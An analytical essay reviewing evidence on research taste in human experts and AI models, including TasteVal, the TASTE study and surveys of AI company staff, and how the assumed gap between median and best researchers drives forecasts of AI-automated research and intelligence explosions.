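TasteVal, the test by Jaffe and Sherburn, gives experts more time and separates judgement from programming. Its 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each of eight problems, in areas such as choosing training data and fine-tuning a language model. The experts first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field. They then described experiments in words, and an AI coding agent, the same one for everyone,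 wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one AI chip. The median expert worked for 67 hours.

Jaffe and Sherburn report "a large variance in human performance" in these attempts. They don't quantify the gap between experts on a single problem or say whether experience or credentials predicted performance. About three experts per problem, with one attempt each, would hardly have been enough to tell. A gap between two experts' results reflects lasting skill, familiarity with that kind of problem and luck, and separating these would require the same people to attempt several problems. The average attempt cost $9,123, so having all 24 experts attempt all eight problems would have cost about $1.75 million and taken each expert more than 500 hours.

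Chance affects the score of even a single experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments nine times each, changing only the random numbers used in training. They estimated that even a perfect forecaster's typical error in predicting an experiment's score would be about a third of the error from guessing that each score would equal the previous one.

The records of the attempts suggest that the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, one of the best AI models in the test, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. A supervisor could probably teach the experts' habit in an afternoon, so some of what looks like research taste may be sound method rather than high intelligence.

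### Measuring taste in hours of compute

Two attempts rarely end on the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn take the weaker attempt's final score and measure how much compute the stronger one needed to reach it. If a researcher takes 20 hours to reach a score that took a colleague all 40, the researcher has twice the colleague's experimental taste, regardless of how much higher they score later. The colleague would have needed a chip twice as fast to keep up, so forecasters can treat taste as a multiplier on compute. It multiplies chip speed rather than the number of chips, because experiments run side by side can't build on each other's results.

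AI models attempted each problem six times, and Jaffe and Sherburn averaged the models' multipliers relative to the best human attempt on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5's average of 2.3 means it needed roughly 17 hours to match what the best expert achieved in 40. But its final results were only 14% better than the best expert's. The two figures differ so much because progress slows as the work goes on, so even a slightly better result takes a lot of extra compute.

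The size of the gap between two researchers therefore depends heavily on the measure. If every doubling of compute improves the final result by 10%, a researcher whose results are 10% better than a colleague's has twice the taste, measured by compute, and one whose results are 33% better has eight times the taste. The two measures agree for driving, because a trucker who covers 15% more miles than average in the same hours also covers the average distance 1.15 times as fast. Comparing researchers by compute and drivers by miles would make the claim look much stronger than comparing both by results. A company that is short of chips may still care most about compute, but it should not expect a researcher with eight times the taste to produce eight times as much value.

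The human baseline is also above the level of a typical expert, because it is the best of three attempts. If experts' taste follows a lognormal distribution, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the median on a log scale. If one standard deviation were a factor of two, the best of three would have 1.8 times the taste of a typical expert, and Opus 5.5 would have about four times. However, part of the best attempt's lead would be luck, and the factor of two is invented. The real factor would be the most useful number for forecasting AI progress, but TasteVal was too small to measure it.

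### Taste without a scoreboard

Everyone in TasteVal received a problem and could see a score after each experiment. The test therefore doesn't measure the ability to choose what to work on, which is much of what researchers mean by taste. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge this and add that frontier research rarely has such a clear measure of progress.

They tested part of the objection by hiding the scoring rule in four of the problems, which made the goals less clear. Two AI models' multipliers fell by roughly half, from 1.12 to 0.54 and from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, the falls could be due to chance. The better model's multiplier remained at least eight times the other's.

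Results from other fields suggest that choosing problems and designing experiments may be different skills. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI models' work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had AI models propose research using only literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models anticipated broad directions about as well as people did, but were far worse at anticipating concrete approaches. However, proposals scored higher the more they resembled what most researchers went on to do, so someone who saw the importance of a neglected problem would also do badly on this test.

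TasteVal also did not require much originality. Of the experts' final submissions, 72% combined published methods, 20% followed an existing recipe and 8% changed a published method. None of them introduced a component new to the literature, nor did any of the AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified. If leading researchers stand out mainly because they find ideas that others can't, as in the apple-picking model, 40 hours on one chip would probably not reveal this advantage.

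### Agreement between researchers

Problem selection is harder to test because nobody knows the right answer in advance. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), an Anthropic study unconnected with TasteVal, used researchers' opinions instead. Ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, judged 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal independently from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in two pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher preferred the same proposal as members of the other pair.

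Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, when chance would have given 50%. After discussion, they agreed 49% of the time overall. Agreement was 68% among judgements that a researcher held with strong confidence, but these accounted for fewer than one in five comparisons.

These percentages are easier to compare with earlier evidence as correlations. If two researchers' scores follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of ρ, the chance that they rank two proposals in the same order is

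1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

Agreement of 53% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09, and 68% to about 0.54. Different supervisors' ratings of the same workers correlate at 0.5 to 0.6. A research manager who judged staff by the quality of their proposals would have a much noisier measure than an ordinary supervisor, unless the manager counted only the clear cases.

Researchers share some standards for judging proposals. On 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread a proposal. One AI model wrote all the proposals, so they may have been closer in quality than those a company normally chooses between.

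Low agreement between researchers is compatible with very large differences in their taste. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, a quarter of researchers always recognise it, and the rest guess. Two researchers picked at random would then agree 53% of the time. They would also agree 53% of the time if all researchers had equally good taste and each picked the better proposal 62% of the time. Telling these cases apart would require carrying out the proposals to see which succeed, and Baig and colleagues did not do this.

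The AI models' results are another reason to doubt that taste is a single ability. At its highest effort setting, Claude Opus 5 was about as efficient as the best human attempts in TasteVal, with a multiplier of 1.29. Yet Baig and colleagues found it did little better than chance at predicting which proposals researchers preferred. The best model they tested, Fable 5, reached 60%. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one of the study's authors distinguishes taste in easy-to-verify research from taste in hard-to-verify research, and taste in safety research from taste in making AI more capable. The author is unsure how well improvement on one test of hard-to-verify research would carry over to another.

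Part of the contrast may come from the tests rather than the models. A model with better judgement than the ten researchers would lose marks in TASTE whenever it disagreed with them. Human abilities also may not separate in the same way. But a forecaster who uses one number for taste assumes that people who choose experiments well also choose problems well, and neither study tested the same people on both.

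### Does general ability predict research performance in AI models?

None of these studies reports cognitive ability test scores for its human experts. For AI models, Jaffe and Sherburn compared TasteVal results with a measure of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single straight line relating the index to the logarithm of the compute multiplier explains 85% of the variation between models, a correlation of 0.92. Psychologists' estimates of the correlation between cognitive ability and job performance in complex jobs range from about 0.2 to 0.6.

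The relation has also become steeper. Since GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, each extra point on the index has been associated with about 16% more experimental taste, compared with about 4.5% for earlier models. This looks like the pattern that forecasters expect among people, in which greater general ability brings large proportional gains in research that don't shrink near the top of the human range.

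However, a model's release date predicts its multiplier almost as well as the index does, explaining 82% of the variation. Models improved at nearly everything between 2023 and 2026, so nearly any two of their abilities would be strongly correlated. Similarly, height predicts vocabulary well among children aged 3 to 15, because both increase with age, but hardly at all among adults. Comparing GPT-4 with Opus 5.5 is more like comparing children of very different ages than comparing two colleagues at an AI company.

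Comparisons between leading models of the same period are more like comparisons between colleagues. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance on TASTE. Fable 5 scored higher, but no model came close to the researchers' estimated 77%. Each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so the gaps between models may be due to chance. Even so, a high general score doesn't seem to guarantee good judgement of research proposals.

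Effort also affects performance, and it is easier to vary in a model than in a person. Jaffe and Sherburn tested Claude Opus 5 at three settings that control how long it thinks. Its compute multiplier was 0.58 at the lowest setting, 0.97 at the middle and 1.29 at the highest. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that a model can more than double its experimental taste by thinking for longer. If people are similar, a researcher who thinks carefully between experiments could outperform a more intelligent colleague who doesn't.

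The results from models are hard to apply to people. Developers usually improve a model's general ability and its research skills together, with more compute and better training data, whereas a clever person who has never studied machine learning can't do AI research at all. A point on the index also has no equivalent on an IQ scale, so the 16% can't be converted into a slope for people. In addition, the same model's multipliers on different TasteVal problems often differ by orders of magnitude, so the average depends heavily on which problems the test includes.

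This may matter less for forecasts about AI systems, though, because forecasters can use the relation among models directly to estimate how much a more capable model would speed up research, without first estimating the relation for people. The estimate still depends on the measure. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results relative to the best expert's has doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration.

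### AI assistance and the gap between researchers

AI tools could change how much human ability matters before AI systems replace researchers altogether. *Equalizer or amplifier?* (Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of whether AI helps stronger or weaker workers more. Access to AI widened the skill gap between chess players because the better players learned more from it. In customer support, programming and professional writing, AI helped less skilled people most, as it did the slower taxi drivers in Yokohama.

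Studies like these mostly sort people by skill or experience rather than cognitive ability, but one study of an earlier technology does use ability scores. Bigoni and colleagues, three of the review's four authors, compared white people born in Britain between 1940 and 1984, whose working lives were increasingly shaped by computers. Among people with the same level of education, the estimated productivity gap between the top and bottom thirds by ability narrowed from one generation to the next, especially among graduates in non-routine, cognitive jobs, the category closest to research. Bigoni and colleagues caution that other social changes over the same decades may explain part of the narrowing.

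None of the studies reviewed involved AI researchers, and the review calls the evidence on AI "still fragmentary and inconclusive". TasteVal doesn't supply the missing evidence, because its experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. It does show one way that tools might make researchers more equal. Everyone had the same coding agent, so a brilliant programmer had little advantage over a mediocre one. In Shockley's model, someone who is 50% better at all eight hurdles has a 26-fold advantage. If AI made everyone equally good at four of them, that advantage would fall to fivefold. But if leading AI researchers differ mainly in taste, equalising their programming would leave most of the difference in place.

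Good judgement could become more valuable as ideas become easier to produce. Suppose a company has enough compute to test one proposal, and the proposals' value follows a normal distribution. Compared with choosing at random, choosing the best of three gains 0.85 standard deviations on average, and choosing the best of a hundred gains 2.5. If AI can write a hundred proposals as easily as people used to write three, a researcher who can recognise the best one will have about three times as large an advantage over a colleague who chooses at random. The low agreement that Baig and colleagues found suggests that few researchers can reliably recognise the best proposal.

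An AI model that chose better than any of them would have the opposite effect, since everyone could reach its level by following its advice. Opus 5.5 may already be good enough to do this for small experiments with a clear score, though not for deciding which problems deserve attention. Researchers would still have to know when to defer to it. Bigoni and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI most helped people who knew their ability was low, so a researcher who overestimates their own taste might gain very little.

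## Estimates by AI company staff and their use in forecasts

No test has yet measured how far the best researchers at an AI company outperform their median colleagues, so forecasters have asked people who work at such companies to guess. Most of the numbers come from two small surveys. Neither measured cognitive ability, and forecasters have extrapolated from the answers well beyond the human range to predict what superhuman AI systems could do.

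### The AI 2027 survey

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends, who were current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to compare two imaginary versions of their company. In one, everyone was as good as the company's best employee, and in the other, everyone was as good as its median employee. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast in the first version. Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected a factor of about four. For research taste, leaving out engineering, the median answer was 3.25.

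Kokotajlo and Lifland use the two answers at different stages of their forecast. A real company already has some of its best people, so raising everyone to that level should produce a gain of less than a factor of 6.25. They guess that the gain is half as large on a logarithmic scale, or √6.25 = 2.5. They use this as the ability factor in their multiplier of 25 for AI systems that match the best researcher.

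For the next milestone, which is two median-to-best gaps beyond the best researcher, they use only the figure for taste, because they expect that engineering will no longer limit research. Each gap is a factor of 3.25, so two gaps multiply to about 10 and raise the multiplier from 25 to 250. Using the overall answer of 6.25 instead would have raised it to nearly 1,000.

Two of Kokotajlo and Lifland's methods for estimating the first milestone give 26 and 24, and they find the agreement surprising. But both methods use the same ability factor, the 2.5 from the eight friends, so the agreement is no check on that factor. A third method, which multiplies guesses about several kinds of improvement, gives 417. They trust this method less and say its result feels too high.

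### What the answers can show

Eight answers is a small sample, and Kokotajlo and Lifland did not pick the respondents at random. Even in a random sample of eight, the range from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest has only a 93% chance of containing the true median. Their own 90% interval for the factor of 2.5 runs from 1.25 to 5, which corresponds to a median-to-best gap of 1.6 to 25. Friends of people who forecast very fast AI progress may also be more likely than their colleagues to think that talent matters enormously.

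The question was also vague. Kokotajlo and Lifland only paraphrase it, and it doesn't specify what the best employee is best at. Elsewhere they say the comparison assumes a fixed compute budget, but a respondent might have pictured a top colleague whose experiments always get priority, an advantage that not everyone can have at once.

Luck could also inflate the gap if respondents judged their colleagues by results. If luck accounted for half of the variance in researchers' records on a logarithmic scale, someone whose record is 6.25 times the median would have a lasting level of performance only about 2.5 times the median.

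People can misjudge productivity multipliers even for their own work. The AI Futures Project cites a METR study in which people overestimated how much AI assistance sped them up. Estimating how fast a company of identical star researchers would work is surely harder, and nobody will ever observe such a company. Questions about events are easier to score. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 "superforecasters" for the probability that AI progress would more than triple in speed if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027.

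Even perfectly accurate answers would not show how much of the gap comes from cognitive ability rather than, say, experience or long hours.

### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

For the AI Futures Model, the forecasters drew on a later survey of 12 people, who compared the taste of top researchers with that of researchers at the 50th and 90th percentiles. Lifland's central estimate was that a 99.9th-percentile researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment they choose as the median researcher does.

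The model treats taste as lognormally distributed. The 99.9th percentile is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by 3.7^(1/3.1), or about 1.5. This is close to the factor of 1.6 for the personal component of physicists' citations, but it applies to a standard deviation of taste, not of cognitive ability. If cognitive ability correlated at 0.31 with the logarithm of taste, one standard deviation more ability would improve taste by only about 14%.

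Lifland also used the survey to check whether returns flatten near the top, and the respondents' answers suggest little flattening. If they had a group of 1,000 researchers in mind, their answers imply almost the same proportional gain per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top (a ratio of 1.01). If they had 100 researchers in mind, the ratio is 0.95.

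The size of the group matters more when the forecasters extrapolate. If a gap of 3.7 covers three standard deviations, a system nine standard deviations above the median has 3.7^(9/3), or about 50 times, the median researcher's taste. If respondents had the best of 100 in mind, 3.7 covers only about 2.3 standard deviations, and the same system has roughly 160 times the median researcher's taste. The model also includes a ceiling on taste, so its actual values grow more slowly than this at high levels.

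The AI Futures Project places its superintelligent AI researcher roughly nine standard deviations above the median researcher at an AI company. To explain what this means, the forecasters imagine drawing an unlimited number of researchers from whatever process produced the company's staff, for example on parallel Earths. About one in 10¹⁹ of them would be that far above the median.

In the model, a company's research effort is its taste multiplied by the rate at which it completes experiments. Its taste is the average of its researchers' taste, which for this distribution is only 9% above the median. Replacing every researcher with one as good as the best would therefore improve the company's taste 3.4-fold. But if the best researchers already choose the most important experiments for everyone else, the company's taste is better than that average and it has less to gain. AI 2027's method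 of taking the square root would give a factor of only 1.9. Lifland has acknowledged that a simple average may be the wrong way to combine researchers, but thinks a more realistic version would be complicated.

The forecasters revised their values in 2026, after seeing early results from a new test of AI systems' research taste. Lifland raised his estimate of the human gap from 3.7 to 4. Kokotajlo's was already about 4, and a third forecaster uses 4.35. They disagree more about how quickly AI systems will improve across the human range as effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms) grows. On the model's scale for this, Lifland estimates 2.3 and Kokotajlo estimates 3.

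Forecasts that stop at full automation can be made without estimating the gap between human researchers. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) doesn't separate research taste from software engineering. It presents its results as predictions of when automation will arrive, and warns that later progress could be faster than it predicts if superhuman taste makes AI development orders of magnitude more efficient.

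### Trading ability for numbers

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), the forecasters Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden instead express improvements in an AI system's research ability as an equivalent number of extra copies. They count a more capable system as one doubling of software if it speeds up research as much as running twice as many copies of the old one would.

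Davidson and Houlden report that toy machine learning experiments suggest doubling the effective compute behind a model through better algorithms is worth about 1.7 doublings of software, equivalent to 3.2 times as many copies. Studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5 doublings, or 5.7 times as many copies. In each figure, half a doubling comes from the new model needing less compute to run, and the rest from it getting more done with the same running compute. Davidson and Houlden trust the toy experiments more and settle on 2 doublings. Neither kind of evidence involves researchers at AI companies, and the human figure also requires a guess about how much effective compute corresponds to a given difference between people.

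Davidson illustrates the reasoning with an example in which a researcher one standard deviation better than average is worth three average ones, and tripling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast. Making researchers five standard deviations better would then make progress 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, times as fast. Davidson accepts that perhaps no number of average researchers could match a genius at that level. The calculation requires only that the estimate for the first standard deviation is right and that each further one speeds up progress by the same factor.

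Davidson and Houlden use the figure of 2 to estimate the model's most important parameter, *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and gradually slows after the initial boost if it is below 1. They start from 1.4, an estimate for computer vision, multiply it by 2 for greater capability, and make several other adjustments, mostly downward, to reach 1.2.

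Davidson and Houlden's conclusion is sensitive to the capability figure. Using 1.7, from the toy experiments, gives an *r* of about 1.0, the threshold for accelerating progress. Using 2.5, from the human studies, gives about 1.5. They allow for an *r* from 0.4 to 3.6 and put the probability that progress accelerates at about 60%.

Davidson later checked the model against the AI 2027 survey. In the model, ten times the effective compute makes research about four times as fast. Davidson compared this with a figure based on the 6.25-fold gap between median and best staff and on an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, of how much effective compute it takes to get from a worse human expert to a better one. This gave a factor of only 2.2 for each tenfold increase in effective compute. At that rate, crossing the whole gap takes about 2.3 tenfold increases, or 200 times the effective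 compute.

If 2.2 is right, the model's capability figure would have to be cut from 2 to about 1.1, which would lower *r* to about 0.7, so progress would slow. There are reasons to think 2.2 is too low. Greenblatt's estimate assumes that some of the extra effective compute goes into running more and faster copies instead of better ones. Davidson also pointed out that 2.2 would make a model with twice the effective compute less useful than a second copy of the old one, which seems wrong. Lifland thought the uncertainty in the inputs was wide enough to include 4.

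Kokotajlo and Lifland get an *r* of about 4 partly from the same survey. They consider a case in which improving AI systems from the level of the median researcher to that of the best takes 50% more cumulative research effort and makes progress about five times as fast. A 50% increase is 0.6 doublings and a fivefold speed-up is 2.3 doublings, so *r* is 2.3/0.6, or about 4. The same eight survey answers are therefore compatible with either explosive progress or a slowdown, depending on how hard it is to improve AI systems across the range of human ability.

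### Slow, normal and automated companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland instead ask how much less progress researchers would make if they were slower, fewer and less able than they are now. Their three imaginary companies all use the same total amount of compute.

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
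| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at the median of a leading AI company | Similar to leading companies after rapid hiring | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| AI chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

The automated company's 50 years represent AI researchers who work 50 times as fast as people for one calendar year. Greenblatt, who did most of the writing, guesses that the normal company would make at least ten times as much progress as the slow one. If so, the automated company should outpace the normal one by at least a similar factor, since the change in workforce from normal to automated is at least as large as the change from slow to normal. Greenblatt's best guess is 20.

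Speed, staff numbers and quality all change together, and Greenblatt doesn't estimate their effects separately. Dividing the total speed-up of 20 by Kokotajlo and Lifland's factor of 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best leaves a factor of roughly 8 for working 50 times as fast with 50 times the staff. If the median-to-best gap were 2 instead of 6.25, quality would contribute √2, or about 1.4, and the total would fall to about 11. Most of the speed-up in this comparison therefore doesn't depend on returns to ability.

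The companies are also least symmetrical in the quality of their researchers, as Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge. The slow company loses its best researchers but keeps the same median, while the automated company raises everyone to the level of its best. If progress depends mainly on a few excellent researchers, losing them would do great damage, but adding thousands more like them may help little. A symmetrical version would make the best researcher at the automated company far better than any human. Greenblatt avoided this because it is harder to imagine.

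Greenblatt's case for symmetry despite such worries rests on a thought experiment about aliens who think 50 times slower than we do and whose best AI researchers are only as good as our median ones. To them, a normal human company would look much like the automated company looks to us. They would be wrong to conclude that faster and better researchers couldn't help much. Greenblatt argues that we should expect the same conclusion to be wrong in our case, unless we have specific evidence that returns start to diminish at our own level.

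One objection is that such evidence exists, because some experiments are informative only when run on models close in size to the largest ones. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* doubts that any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2, released in 2019, could have produced today's reasoning models. Greenblatt replies that the automated company could aim for smaller models and run many experiments near that size. It might use 1,000 times less training compute, a loss equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress, and make up for it by learning faster.

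### What staff expect from more labour

Other estimates from company staff suggest that extra labour alone would bring modest gains. In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that everyone at their company had 30 AI copies, each working 30 times as fast, while compute kept growing at its usual rate. According to Forethought, they estimated that overall AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast as it is now, with a geometric mean of 5.

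If 900 times as much labour increases speed fivefold, each doubling of labour increases it by only about 18%. The obvious reason is that each copy has far less compute to work with than an employee has now. The interviewers also asked about ways of getting more from the same compute, such as catching bugs before an experiment runs, setting better priorities and testing ideas at a smaller scale. Multiplied together, those answers give a 14-fold speedup on average, nearly three times what the same five people estimated directly. The results of the survey of eight friends may depend just as much on how the question divides up the work.

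Polls about compute suggest a less severe effect. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked six AI safety researchers how fast they would progress with a tenth of their compute, and the median answer was 60% of their current pace. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median respondent expected ten times the compute to make their research between 1.2 and 2 times as fast. Few respondents do the most compute-intensive research, so Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 60% to 40% for leading companies. They then extrapolated to a thirtieth of the compute and got 22%, although their formula gives 26%.

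The imaginary copies in the interviews are exactly as good as the employees they replace, so the interviews don't test returns to ability. Their results still make ability more important to the forecasts. If 900 times the labour brings only a fivefold speed-up, continued acceleration on fixed compute has to come mostly from learning more per experiment, which a shortage of compute doesn't prevent.

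### Beyond the best human

Kokotajlo and Lifland argue for large returns above the human range mainly because they see no sign of returns levelling off within it. They add that the median researcher at a leading company probably has at least three times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly ten times. They argue that it would be a strange coincidence if the limit lay exactly at the best person alive today. They speculate that the population of, say, a thousand or a million Earths would include someone with about ten times the taste of today's best researcher.

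A lognormal distribution gives a smaller figure. Suppose the world has 100,000 AI researchers and the best has between 10 and 30 times the taste of the median, roughly as Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures imply. The best researcher on a thousand Earths would then be 2 to 3 times as good as ours, and the best on a million Earths 4 to 7 times as good. Reaching ten would require a longer tail than the lognormal distribution that Kokotajlo and Lifland assume for researchers within a company. This doesn't cap what AI systems could achieve, because AI developers aren't limited to the human design.

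Returns to ability might even increase beyond the human range. An AI system more capable than anyone before it could find many ideas that are easy for it but were nearly impossible for everyone else, and it would have no competition for them. Davidson suggests looking for this effect among people, since the best researcher should already benefit from it. The gap between the tenth-best researcher and the best might then be as valuable as the gap between the median and the best. Lifland's ratios of 0.95 and 1.01 show no such increase, but the impressions of 12 people would be unlikely to reveal one.

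Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, would never play as well as the best chess programs even after studying for billions of years. But a chess program can quickly test its ideas by playing itself, whereas an AI researcher has to wait for experiments and can learn only a limited amount from each one, even with perfect judgement. In Epoch AI's example, a perfect researcher would get at most ten insights from the ten experiments, or 3.3 times as many as the superstar. Larger gains would require designing more informative experiments.

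*Scaling laws vs individual differences* argues that returns to intelligence diminish around the human level. One of its arguments is that across species, intelligence seems to increase slowly with brain size, following a power law, so a noticeable improvement takes a great many extra neurons. The AI Futures Model also assumes a power law for taste as effective compute grows, so the two differ more in the steepness of the curve than in its shape.

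Estimates of how steeply AI ability rises with effective compute vary widely. Redwood Research suggests that ten times the effective compute improves an AI system by about one standard deviation on the human scale, "with big error bars". The correlation between brain size and IQ in people would suggest two to six standard deviations. If each standard deviation multiplies research taste by 1.5, these estimates imply that ten times the effective compute multiplies taste by anywhere from 1.5 to more than 11.

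### A gap of 2 instead of 6

The AI Futures Model shows most clearly how much the human gap could matter. It allows for what the forecasters call a taste-only singularity, in which better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed arrive sooner than the last, with no extra compute or coding. Whether this happens depends on two quantities. The first, *β*, measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves. The second, *m*, is the number of times taste doubles when software efficiency doubles. Each doubling of research speed takes

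2^(*β*/*m* − 1)

times as long as the one before. Lifland's median values in December 2025 were 0.315 for *β* and 0.248 for *m*, so each doubling took about 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the model's simulations, which vary these values, the doublings got shorter.

Because *m* is proportional to the logarithm of the human gap, lowering the gap from 3.7 to 2 reduces *m* to 0.131, and raising it to 6 increases *m* to 0.340. The table shows this effect and the AI 2027 multipliers recalculated with the same gap for both overall skill and taste.

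| Gap between median and best researcher | AI 2027 multiplier when AI matches the best researcher | AI 2027 multiplier for a superintelligent researcher | Length of each doubling relative to the last, AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 57 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 20 | 320 | 1.15 |
| 6 | 24 | 880 | 0.95 |

In the AI 2027 forecast, reducing the gap from 6 to 2 slows the superintelligent researcher's progress about 16-fold. In the AI Futures Model, the same change makes each doubling of research speed take much longer than the last, instead of less time. If the first doubling takes a month in both cases, five doublings take four and a half months with a gap of 6 and more than six years with a gap of 2. The difference would be smaller in the full model, where growing compute and better coding also speed up research.
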